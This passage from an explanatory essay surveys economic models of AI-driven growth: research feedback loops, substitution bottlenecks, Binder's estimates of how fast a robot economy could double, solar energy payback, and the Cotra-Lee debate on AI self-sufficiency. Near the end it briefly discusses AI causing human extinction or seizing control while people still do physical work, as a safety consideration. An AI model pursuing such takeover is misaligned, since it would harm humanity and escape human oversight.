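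The six years are counted from full automation of software research, so the figure is not a forecast of when that will happen. The 5 per cent is more surprising, because it suggests that the rest of the economy would need little automation of its own to accelerate too, provided the software loop was already strong.

### What money and data add

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* extends Cunningham and colleagues' model of AI companies with the economic loop. Progress in algorithms then sustains its own acceleration if the sum of three channels is greater than 1:

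core loop + training and data loop + research spending loop > 1.

The core loop is inside the AI companies. Based on the figures for Anthropic, it contributes very roughly 0.6 (the 9 per cent found divided by the 15 per cent needed), so the other two channels would have to contribute about 0.4 to bring the total to 1.

In the training and data loop, more capable AI raises economic output. The extra output pays for training chips and generates data, and both make the AI more capable. If this loop were strong enough, AI could keep accelerating even if nobody discovered a better algorithm. In the research spending loop, the extra output pays for AI researchers and for chips to run experiments.

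Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate these channels, which would require five more elasticities, but they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the core one. They also assume that spending on chips and data rises in proportion to output, and that the quantities bought rise in proportion to spending. The second assumption is reasonable for one company, which can usually buy more chips without much affecting their price. If every company tries to buy more at once and the fabs are already full, much of the extra money goes into higher prices.

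In the formulas, output can be either GDP or the revenue of a single company. Using company revenue makes the loop look more self-contained than it is, because that revenue comes from customers whose incomes may not depend on AI at all. A company's revenue can grow for years as customers shift their spending from other things, but the economy as a whole has no outside customers.

The money also depends on AI being good at work that people will pay for. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output. An AI might become superhuman at speeding up training code but remain mediocre at running a warehouse. Algorithms could then improve faster while the economic loop stayed weak.

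Data might help AI to spread into such work. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which production generates data, the data make machines more productive, and machines take over more tasks. The data are specific to a task, so a financial model's training data will not teach a robot to perform surgery, although data from one task may help with similar ones.

Counterintuitively, the model implies that an economy is more likely to become fully automated when its tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Suppose an economy uses both accounting and plumbing. If more accounting could make up for less plumbing, automation would concentrate in accounting, where data are plentiful, and machines might never learn plumbing. If the economy cannot do without plumbing, people keep doing it in the short run, but their work generates data that eventually lets machines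 take over.

Automation takes a long time to finish. If the stock of machines stays fixed, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power law in time. In the simplest case, the share halves each time the elapsed time doubles. If it took 10 years to reach 10 per cent, it would take 10 more to reach 5 per cent and another 20 to reach 2.5 per cent. Data may spill over strongly within a core of similar industries and only weakly to the rest. The core would then automate quickly while people still did most of the work elsewhere.

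When the economy can also build more machines, the data loop produces explosive growth, even if the benefit of adding more data shrinks rapidly and machines wear out quickly. That result depends on data staying equally useful as they age. Old recordings of how to drive a car or fill in a tax return may become less useful as roads and tax laws change, which would weaken the loop.

### The last 5 per cent again

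In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) treat AI as the latest stage of automation that began more than 200 years ago. That history gives a reason to expect bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites Jones's example of the desktop computer, which has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. American income per person still grew by about 2 per cent a year, because the tasks that computers could not do continued to limit output even as computing became vastly cheaper.

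The formal argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0.5 and the price of an input doubles relative to the others, buyers cut their relative use of it by only about 30 per cent, so they spend more on it than before. At σ = 0, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions. When σ is below 1, every input is essential, and an unlimited supply of some cannot make up for a fixed supply of the rest.

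Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for the limit. If one input stays fixed and all others become unlimited, output can rise at most by a factor of

(1/s)^(σ/(1−σ)),

where s is the fixed input's initial share of costs. If s is 5 per cent and σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and output can never exceed 20 times its starting level.

An input that stays fixed, perhaps the work of nurses or electricians, limits growth gradually. If all the other inputs increase 19-fold, output rises tenfold and the fixed input's share of income climbs from 5 to 50 per cent. If they increase a hundredfold, output rises about 17-fold, the fixed input's share reaches about 84 per cent, and further automation adds little to output.

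A twentyfold increase is still enormous. It would take about 150 years at 2 per cent annual growth, and about eleven and a half years at 30 per cent. A bottleneck of this size would rule out endless acceleration, but it would not prevent a decade of faster growth than any in history.

The limit is also very sensitive to σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for their main results, which lowers the limit to about 3.6 times, while 0.75 would raise it to 8,000 times. They choose a low value partly because of how past automation has worked, and cite a recent estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour. Nobody knows whether these values would hold in an economy full of capable robots.

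Less complete automation brings small gains. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software would raise American GDP by about 2 per cent at σ = 0.5, because software is only about 2 per cent of the economy. Unlimited free cognitive labour, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise it by 18 per cent at σ = 0.3. These calculations leave out any new ideas the extra thinking might produce.

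Research has its own bottlenecks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines do the vast majority of such tasks.

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks exist, but find that their result still holds if task automation advances fast enough. The formula gives an idea of how fast. At σ = 0.5, halving the share of work that machines cannot do doubles the limit, from 20 times to 40, so output could double every year for as long as that share halved every year. At σ = 0.3, each doubling of the limit requires cutting the remaining share to about a fifth, which is far harder to keep up.

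### Six years or forty

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. Growth is explosive if a number Φ, which has the same role as the dominant eigenvalue, is above 1. They estimate Φ at 0.95 if machines keep improving as they have across American business, and at 2.06 if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

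When Φ is 0.95, long-run growth still depends on population growth. The long-run growth rate of income per person is Φn/(1−Φ), where n is the population's growth rate. With a constant population, it would be zero. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year, it would eventually reach 19 per cent, but in the simulation growth has reached only 2.5 per cent by 2075.

At 2.06, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. So even Jones and Tonetti, whose subtitle is "How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion", do not rule out an explosion. They disagree with Davidson and colleagues mostly about how long it would take.

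Much of that gap comes from where the loop starts. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for a single loop, in which the time to a singularity is 1/((Φ−1)g) and g is the initial growth rate. With Φ at 2.06 and growth at 4.2 per cent, the formula gives about 23 years. The full simulation gives 40 years because the weak links slow the loop. But the efficiency of AI software has been roughly tripling every year, and at that initial rate a Φ of only 1.15 would give a singularity in about six years. This shows how a loop that begins in software could be much faster than one that begins in the average industry, although Davidson and colleagues did not calculate their figure this way.

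Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) makes a related criticism of the slower forecast. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves every task. Coey argues that the model therefore cannot represent AI research feeding back on itself, or companies aiming their research at whatever task is holding them up. Companies would have a very strong incentive to automate a bottleneck that takes half of all income. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers whose number grows with investment, which would directly relieve the shortage of human labour. He admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building them into a working model. Davidson and colleagues' model makes one of these changes by using separate sectors.

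Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) goes further and forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The growth models cannot settle this judgement about timing, because each takes the pace of automation from past data or an assumption.

Yale economist Pascual Restrepo's model assumes that AI can do any human task given enough compute. According to Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, AI eventually automates all work essential to growth in this model, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Compute then replaces labour as the input whose supply matters most.

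Bara changes one assumption, so that physical work needs far more compute than cognitive work. In a numerical example, compute grows by about 22 per cent a year, and machines can do all the cognitive work after about 12 years and all the physical work after about 92. If compute instead tripled every year, as American AI capacity recently has, those times would fall to about 2 and 17 years. Either way, automating the physical work takes a hundred-million-fold increase in compute, and somebody would have to manufacture and power that compute. If machines can never do some essential physical task, people permanently keep a share of income.

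### Hammond's doubts

Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about technology policy, doubts that this kind of growth theory can support such forecasts at all. He wrote in 2023 about Erdil and Besiroglu's paper and an earlier report by Davidson, but most of his objections also apply to the newer model.

Hammond objects that small changes in the assumptions produce very different futures. If returns are slightly too low, growth fades, and if they are slightly higher, output accelerates towards infinity. He also expects the return on research to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu keep it at 0.32. They reply to the first objection that acceleration does not depend on one exact value, because output's response to machines can fall from 1 to 0.68 before acceleration stops. That margin would disappear if Hammond is right about research. The 0.32 comes from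 an economy whose researchers were all human, so it is weak evidence about an economy with a thousand times as many researchers.

Hammond's second objection is that increasing returns in one industry need not produce increasing returns for the whole economy. He imagines a pizzeria that reinvests its earnings in making pizza more efficiently. Eventually people have had enough pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help much in making hamburgers. The feedback matrix can represent this, since each industry has its own row and the effects between industries can be small. But the more kinds of product there are, the more thinly research is spread among them, and the harder it is to know whether the eigenvalue is above 1.

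Hammond also asks who would buy all the output. If owners of capital spent everything on more capital, production would grow faster than consumption and profits would collapse. But fast growth does not require people to stop consuming. Jones and Tonetti assume that a fifth of output goes into new capital, and the share invested in Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 example is about the same. People in such an economy could consume most of its output and still get richer quickly. Hammond's worry is more serious if nearly all the income goes to a few owners who want little more than they already have.

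Hammond's own forecast draws on work by Thomas Philippon, who found that productivity tends to rise by a roughly constant amount each year, so the percentage gain shrinks as the total grows. A major technology such as electricity makes the yearly amount larger. Hammond expects AI to do the same, with growth speeding up dramatically and eventually settling down. He struggles to imagine 30 per cent growth lasting.

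Other economists expect less. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply that year in which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7 points. We can learn little from either estimate about an economy in which AI does all the software research.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that many objections to explosive growth are not quantified, so it is unclear whether a given bottleneck would cap growth at 3 per cent or at 300. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against placing much confidence in that estimate. They also tested one practical obstacle, the time it takes to turn investment into working AI systems. In their model, even a delay of a few years lowered the growth rate only slightly.

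## How fast a fully automated US economy could reproduce itself

Damon Binder's 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how fast the US economy could reproduce itself if AI and robots did all the work with today's production methods. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses official records of what each American industry buys and owns. By contrast, growth models usually treat lathes, motorways and chip fabs as a single quantity called capital, so they can't show which would be hardest to multiply.

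Binder finds that output could double in a little over a year if the economy reinvested everything, and in a little over two years if people consumed nearly half of the surplus. Doubling currently takes decades. His figures give the fastest growth that today's methods allow once no job needs a person, and he does not estimate how likely that is. He calls them conservative because better methods would allow faster growth.

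### What industries buy from one another

An input-output table is a grid of official statistics that records what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. For example, the cell where the steel row meets the car column shows how many dollars of steel go into each dollar of cars. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was off by only a couple of percentage points. Military planners adopted the method to work out how quickly industry could switch to making weapons.

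The von Neumann growth rate, which the mathematician John von Neumann worked out, is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its surplus output.

Imagine an economy with a single industry, whose product serves as both material and equipment. It makes $100 worth of the product a year, using $70 worth of equipment. Production uses up $50 worth as material, and replacing the tenth of the equipment that wears out takes another $7. The other $43 can become new equipment, so the stock grows by 43/70 a year. Per dollar of output, this is

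growth rate = 0.5/0.7 − 0.1 ≈ 0.61 a year.

The 0.61 growth rate compounds continuously because new equipment immediately starts producing more equipment. The economy is about 84 per cent larger after a year and doubles in 1.1 years.

Real economies grow far more slowly because little of their output goes to expanding capacity. Americans, for instance, consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building many more factories today would not help much, since there would not be enough workers to staff them.

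The full calculation has 398 industries. It looks for the growth rate g in

(I − A − D)x = gKx,

where x lists the output of each industry. A gives the materials and services used up per dollar of output, D the equipment that needs replacing each year, and K the equipment and buildings required. (I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged.) The left side is what remains of each product after production and replacement, and the right side is what the industries need in order to grow at rate g. With one industry, A is 0.5, D is 0.07 and K is 0.7, which gives 0.61 again.

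Only one mix of outputs lets every industry grow at this same rate. Finding that mix is an eigenvalue problem, like the one for the feedback matrix of research sectors, and 1/g is the dominant eigenvalue of (I − A − D)⁻¹K. The fastest-growing mix is very different from America's present one. Construction makes up about 20 per cent of output instead of 5, and machinery 17 per cent instead of 1. Robot manufacturing is only 1.4 per cent and data centres 0.5 per cent, because most of the effort goes into heavy industry.

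Binder uses American tables for 2017 and statistics on the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. He also assigns industries their share of public roads, water systems and power companies, which raises the total stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. If labour costs nothing and equipment runs as much as it does now, the von Neumann rate is 0.61 a year. The numbers in the one-industry example were chosen to match this rate.

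The result does not seem specific to American industry. Using coarser data for 16 rich countries, Binder gets an average rate of 0.54, the same as the US rate in those data. The rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France.

### From free labour to a doubling every two years

Binder then adds the costs and delays that a real robot economy would face. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it, and equipment runs around the clock from the third row on.

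| What the calculation includes | Growth rate (a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, equipment used as now | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| The cost of robots and compute | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Heavier use of equipment | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Resource depletion | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Binder assumes here that robots can replace people, which is disputed, and asks what they would cost. A machine's payback time is how long it must run to produce as much as was used to make it. In his example, a robot body costs $30,000 and works day and night, replacing labour worth $30 an hour. It therefore earns about $260,000 a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Humanoid robots now typically cost far more, in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, though Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500.

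The robots also need computing power, as do the AI systems that replace office workers. Binder uses an estimate that about a thousand trillion calculations a second would match a human brain. On that estimate, one server, costing $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could replace about 130 workers. Plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of ten thousand.

If equipment is used as it is now, making both robots and compute ten times as expensive lowers growth from 0.56 to 0.33 a year and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Binder has since written that a tenfold increase in cost would not affect growth significantly, which is hard to reconcile with his own numbers. In a reply to readers, he accepts that compute costing a thousand times as much could slow growth substantially, but he doubts that it would stay so expensive for long.

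Heavier use of factories more than makes up for the cost of the robots. Many factories now stand idle at night and on weekends, when robots could keep working. The table's growth rate of 0.79 a year assumes wartime-style operation with normal stops for maintenance. If no machine ever stopped, the rate would be 1.26 a year. Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere in between. If machines wore out faster the more they ran, the wartime-style rate would fall by only about 2.5 percentage points.

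### Copper, oil and waiting

Mining companies tend to dig the richest deposits first, so each further tonne of metal takes more equipment. Copper is the bulk metal for which this matters most. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would mean mining as much again, about 800 million tonnes. The copper content of the ore would fall from roughly 0.5 to 0.37 per cent, and each tonne of copper would need 1.4 times as much mining equipment.

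For an economy ten times the present size, each tonne of copper would need about 3.3 times as much equipment. The ore would be approaching 0.1 per cent copper, below which the copper atoms are locked inside other minerals and extraction takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, though the wires must be thicker. Neither aluminium ore nor iron ore is close to running out. Binder estimates that costlier metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

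Oil is a much harder limit. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and roughly 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Building a second copy of today's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and growing the economy to five times its present size would take more oil than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy reached eight to ten times its present size. Coal is far more abundant, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

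The depletion row of the table doubles the equipment needed for mining and for oil and gas. Binder intends this to cover the switch away from fossil fuels as well, but it probably doesn't cover enough. When he models an all-electric economy directly, using costs projected for 2030, growth is 0.45 a year with solar panels and four hours of batteries, or 0.50 with nuclear power. Both rates are well below 0.70, and four hours of batteries would not last the night. If delays and consumption reduced the solar rate about as much as they reduce similar rates in Binder's tables, output would take roughly three and a half years to double instead of 2.2.

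Davidson and Hadshar, whose estimate of industrial growth is close to Binder's, also guess that resources won't stop that growth, because people have got around past shortages with substitutes, better mining and less waste. This fairly describes the industrial era, but for most of history before it, a limited supply of good land held back output.

Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. A half-built power station ties up steel and machinery that could have been used to make more machinery. If the economy doubles every ten months, a two-year project means forgoing more than one doubling. In the one-industry example, a six-month delay before new equipment came into use would cut the growth rate from 0.61 to a little under 0.5.

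For the table, Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Materials arrive throughout construction, so an average wait of six months corresponds to a one-year construction time. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Delays alone do not stop fast growth. With an average wait of two years for buildings, the rate before depletion would still be about 0.5, down from 0.79.

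The largest reduction comes from consumption. Binder uses a standard economic formula for how much a society would choose to save:

growth rate = (von Neumann rate − discount rate) / elasticity of marginal utility.

The discount rate is how much less people value consumption for each year they have to wait. The elasticity of marginal utility is how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year and an elasticity of 1.5, the economy reinvests a little over half of its surplus, which lowers 0.59 to roughly 0.32, as in the table's last row. Ten per cent is high, but people who feared political upheaval or a catastrophe would have good reason to consume sooner.

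### Getting there from today's economy

All these rates are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The US has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long it would take to shift to the right mix.

Binder begins with a simple case in which investors fund a separate economy of robot factories that reinvests everything it makes. The United States spends about 13 per cent of GDP on structures, equipment and housing. If investors put that much into the robot economy every year, total output would double in about five years. If they put in 0.1 per cent, it would take about twelve. Cutting the investment 130-fold delays the doubling by only about seven years because the robot factories soon make far more equipment than the investors supply. Binder can treat the outside investment as a temporary start-up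 cost because he assumes full closure, whereas the factory with 95 per cent closure needed more from its supplier at every doubling.

The more detailed version follows 71 industries. It assumes that people keep consuming what they consume today and that each year's surplus goes wherever it will speed up growth most. The machinery and metals industries double within months because the country now makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important industries because they are already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of equipment relative to their output.

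With equipment used as now and no construction delays, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 1.9 years to double again. Running equipment around the clock shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but an average construction delay of half a year lengthens it to about four. If people also consume half of GDP, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second 2.3. With a savings rate of 30 per cent and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Electricity supply might therefore grow slowly in the early years of an industrial explosion.

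Taking apart existing buildings and machines for their components would save a few months at most. Most of them are used to make things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories. Reinvesting more than about 70 per cent of output would not help, because growth is then limited by how fast the industries that make equipment can expand.

If equipment runs around the clock, the number of robots rises from almost none to about 20 million after four years and hundreds of millions after eight, by which point it doubles roughly every year. Binder compares this with Epoch AI's findings that established kinds of robot have taken 10 to 16 months to double in number and that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

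Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also estimate that fully autonomous robot factories could double about once a year with existing physical technology. They expect AI to direct human workers for a period before that. The agreement between the two estimates is some reassurance about the arithmetic, but it is little evidence that the factories can run without people, since both estimates assume they can.

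### How long a power supply takes to pay for itself

Every industry needs energy, so how fast an economy can expand its power supply limits how fast the rest of it can grow. The energy payback time of a power source is how long it must run to produce the energy used in building it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. Even if energy were the only input needed to make more panels, their number could not grow faster than 1 divided by the payback time, or 0.1 a day.

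Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same idea to whole industries, calculating how long the equipment in each must run to replace itself and everything that went into it. This takes under three weeks for steelmaking and about a month for machine tools. Solar generation with present technology takes about 1.6 years, far longer than any other industry Binder lists.

That payback time alone caps growth at 1/1.6, or roughly 0.64 a year. Once Binder includes the other industries, solar power limits the whole economy to about 0.48 a year, a doubling every 17 months before accounting for delays or consumption. An economy that burned fossil fuels could reach 1.15, which is higher than his earlier 0.79 because he has removed buildings and equipment that exist only to serve human workers. If energy were free, growth would reach about 1.5, and steel and machine tools would become the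 limit.

Economic theory also supports focusing on solar power. *Energy and Growth* (Lemoine 2025) concludes that only a manufactured energy source, such as solar panels, can sustain growth in the long run, because mines and wells become depleted, whereas an economy can use energy to make more panels. Growth can continue if the panels return enough energy for the energy invested in them and other inputs can partly substitute for energy. It can also continue if robots make the panels, and robots and energy make more robots. Binder's economy meets the second condition. Lemoine adds that coal and oil may still have been necessary first, and a robot economy would presumably also use them to build its first panels.

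### A solar grid that lasts one year

Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, and most of their mass helps them survive decades outdoors. Durability matters much less in a fleet that doubles every few months, because most of its panels are always nearly new. So Binder, with help from Claude, sketched a solar grid in which every component has to last only one year.

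The panels use very thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light well, under a light protective film. With enough storage to supply power at night and lines to carry it 1,000 kilometres, the grid would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make its materials. Over its one-year life it would produce about 35 times that energy, compared with 25 times for a panel that lasts 25 years and takes a year to generate the energy used to make it. If industry made the materials with the least energy that thermodynamics allows, the ten days would fall to about three.

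These figures leave out the energy used to build the factories. In a slow economy that hardly matters, since a smelter that runs for 30 years spreads its cost over a vast amount of metal. In a fast-growing one, most smelters are new and have made little so far. An aluminium smelting cell has to run for 16 days before the energy passing through it equals the energy that went into building it, and a fab for power electronics for about 150. Binder's estimates for all the steps add up to

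payback time = 10.4 + 154g days,

where g is the growth rate per day. Faster growth therefore lengthens the payback time, and a longer payback time slows growth. The two balance at a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, with a payback of nearly 19 days and a doubling every 13. The time needed to process materials and build the factories stretches the doubling to 16 days.

Moving materials between sites would add more time to each doubling. Binder tried delays of up to twelve days at every link in the supply chain, for several versions of the grid, and the doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

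The sketch depends on abundant robot labour and on stacked perovskite cells, which nobody yet makes on a large scale. Building these cells would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings from the world's present power use. Seawater contains more iodine, and Binder thinks other cell designs could avoid caesium.

The estimate is useful evidence that physics would allow energy supply to double faster than every year or two. It is much weaker evidence about what human or AI engineers would build in the first few years after automation. The rest of the economy also might not keep up with the grid. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains than solar panels, and Binder thinks they might limit growth more, but has no comparable estimate for them.

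### If some jobs still need people

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a post sharing an interview with Binder, Grilo (2026) writes that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. This seems right, because input-output tables record what a steel mill buys but not whether a robot can repair the mill.

Binder responds to doubts about full automation by arguing that a few remaining human jobs would not limit growth for a long time. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move into it, so output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That is more than four doublings, and he expects machines to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

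The arithmetic is sound as long as the freed workers can do the work that is left. If that work is carrying boxes or checking deliveries, most could learn it in a week. If it is maintaining the machines in a chip fab, there may be only a few thousand people in the world who can do it, and a laid-off accountant won't learn it quickly. The economy could then stall long before it had grown twentyfold.

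Automating the remaining tasks could take a long time if the pace is similar to the past. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti estimate that, historically, around 2 per cent of the tasks still done by humans were automated each year. At that rate, reducing the human share of tasks from a half to a twentieth would take more than a century. They measured the rate with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and call the measurement "heroic", so I wouldn't rely on the exact number.

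A firmer result is that past growth depended heavily on automating new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American business had automated nothing new after 1950, it would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. The economy Binder describes can grow by adding machines, without productivity growth, but only after machines can do everything. The pace of automation therefore determines when his growth rates begin to apply.

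Keeping production methods fixed makes the estimate too low in some ways and too high in others. Factories designed for robots would not need car parks or wide aisles, and larger volumes usually bring costs down. But the tables average over whole industries, which can hide a single machine that is very hard to make. Binder also treats the economy as closed, so domestic factories must supply any extra output, although America now depends on imports for its most advanced chips. He is sceptical that chip-making would hold back growth, but says he has not investigated it in detail and could be missing a bottleneck inside a larger sector.

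### Who would save, and who would buy

Gross private investment in the United States is about 18 per cent of GDP, far below the rates that give the fastest growth. Low saving would slow the transition, but in Binder's model utilities would still double in under six years if people consumed 80 per cent of GDP, assuming that equipment runs around the clock and there are no construction delays. Once the economy has settled into its fastest-growing mix, reinvesting half of output would double it every 20 months.

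Binder expects competition to keep savings high. Suppose two countries of equal size can each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if they reinvest everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first will have about twice the output of the second after two years. In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder makes a related argument about regulation. He accepts that it would slow the spread of robots, but thinks that competition would undermine it, because some country would allow them and grow rich enough to tempt the others.

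That reasoning is most convincing for countries that already have the necessary factories. A small country that welcomed robots would still have to buy them, along with chips, from the few countries that can make them, and those countries could refuse to sell. Rivalry gives governments a motive to block each other's growth as well as to pursue their own.

Hammond's question about who would buy all the output applies here too. Binder points out that giving everyone in the world a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output that doubles every 20 months grows tenfold in about five and a half years. Demand could therefore justify several doublings, though perhaps not decades of them.

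If machines do all the work, most people will have no wages, and whether they can buy a house will depend on what they own or what governments give them. Binder recognises the danger and compares a fully automated state to one that lives on oil revenue and can neglect its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. His calculation would still hold in such a state, since its rulers could order weapons and more factories whether or not anyone else could afford a house.

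## The dispute over AI that needs no people

Binder's growth rates apply only once machines can do every job, and well-informed people disagree by decades about how soon that could happen.

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a test in Planned Obsolescence of whether AI systems could maintain themselves and keep multiplying if every human died. She thinks AI might pass within five years, and more likely than not within ten. In a debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, Lee put the chance of AI passing within twenty years at under 10 per cent. His median forecast was fifty years, and he gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

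Cotra wanted a clearer target than "artificial general intelligence", a term that some people were already applying to Claude Opus 4.5 while others thought the model fell well short. Her test also matters for AI safety, because AI systems that killed everyone before they could run their own power stations would soon lose power. AI would therefore probably need to become self-sufficient before causing human extinction. She doesn't take much comfort from this, because AI might seize control while people still did the physical work.

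### What the machines would have to do

Robots would first have to keep the existing equipment running, which means repairing and eventually replacing power stations, the grid and the buildings that house the chips.

The AI could first multiply by becoming more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build data centres and power plants for the chips. Over longer periods, the AI would need new sources of energy and materials. It would also have to cope with the heat and pollution from its own industry and prepare for rare events such as geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids. Cotra thinks all this would take new science as well as labour.

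### NASA's factory on the Moon

In 1980, a study group for NASA worked through a smaller version of this problem when it designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. A spacecraft would deliver a 100-ton "seed", and robots would unpack it, lay a floor of melted rock, put up a roof of solar cells and start digging. The factory would then turn lunar soil into 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

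The group defined closure as a factory's ability to produce at least everything it consists of and needs. Such a factory has to process its own materials, generate its own energy and control its own work. It also has to make enough of each part, fast enough. A factory that can make every type of ball bearing it uses, but only half as many as a copy of itself requires, still depends on a supplier.

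The estimate of 90 to 96 per cent closure came from earlier studies of plants that did not copy themselves, so it is only a rough guide to a plant that does. The "vitamin parts" sent from Earth would be light but hard-to-make items such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

The group calculated that the factory could get more than 90 per cent of the materials for each kilogram of machinery by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil. Getting all of them would take 45 kilograms of soil if the machines used only 18 chemical elements, and nearly 3,000 if they used the 84 that American industry used, because the scarcest element determines how much soil the robots must dig. The group concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 per cent might be cheaper.

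Industry on Earth already makes all of its own machines, but it uses human workers to do so. In Cotra's test, people are the "vitamin parts", the inputs that must be supplied from outside. The NASA group thought industry on Earth was highly unlikely to do without people in the near term, because some tasks would prove harder to automate than expected.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a Japanese plant, due to open in November 1980, in which robots would make other robots. The owner, Fujitsu FANUC, planned to start with 100 supervisory staff and $70 million of output a year, and expected to reach 200 staff and $300 million within five years. Output per worker would have more than doubled, but the plant would still have needed twice as many workers. Lee expects automation to continue in roughly this way, with companies hiring people for the last few per cent of the work as they expand.

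### Hands, and the brains to use them

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the AI that controls them. If she is right, better AI could make the existing hardware useful quite suddenly, and manufacturers would by then already be producing it in growing numbers.

Lee puts more emphasis on robots' bodies, especially the hands. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up something fragile requires exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack even the sensors to collect the data they would need to learn human touch. Others reply that robots don't need to copy human senses. Self-driving cars compensate for their cameras' weaknesses with lidar and radar,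 and a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared.

There is some evidence for Cotra's view. In their Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) point out that better software has often compensated for limited robot hardware. The company Physical Intelligence, for example, has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. But even if engineers solve the problem of touch, manufacturers may struggle to get enough sensors. In *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, McKinsey expects force and touch sensors to be among the parts most likely to stay scarce, because no other industry already makes suitable ones in bulk.

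Demonstration videos do little to settle the matter. Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, or a room arranged to suit the robot.

Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots might be able to do most tasks with clumsy hands, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. He worries more about reliability than about dexterity.

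### Robots that wear out

Lee imagines a robot prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week, the robot won't be worth using, however good its software is.

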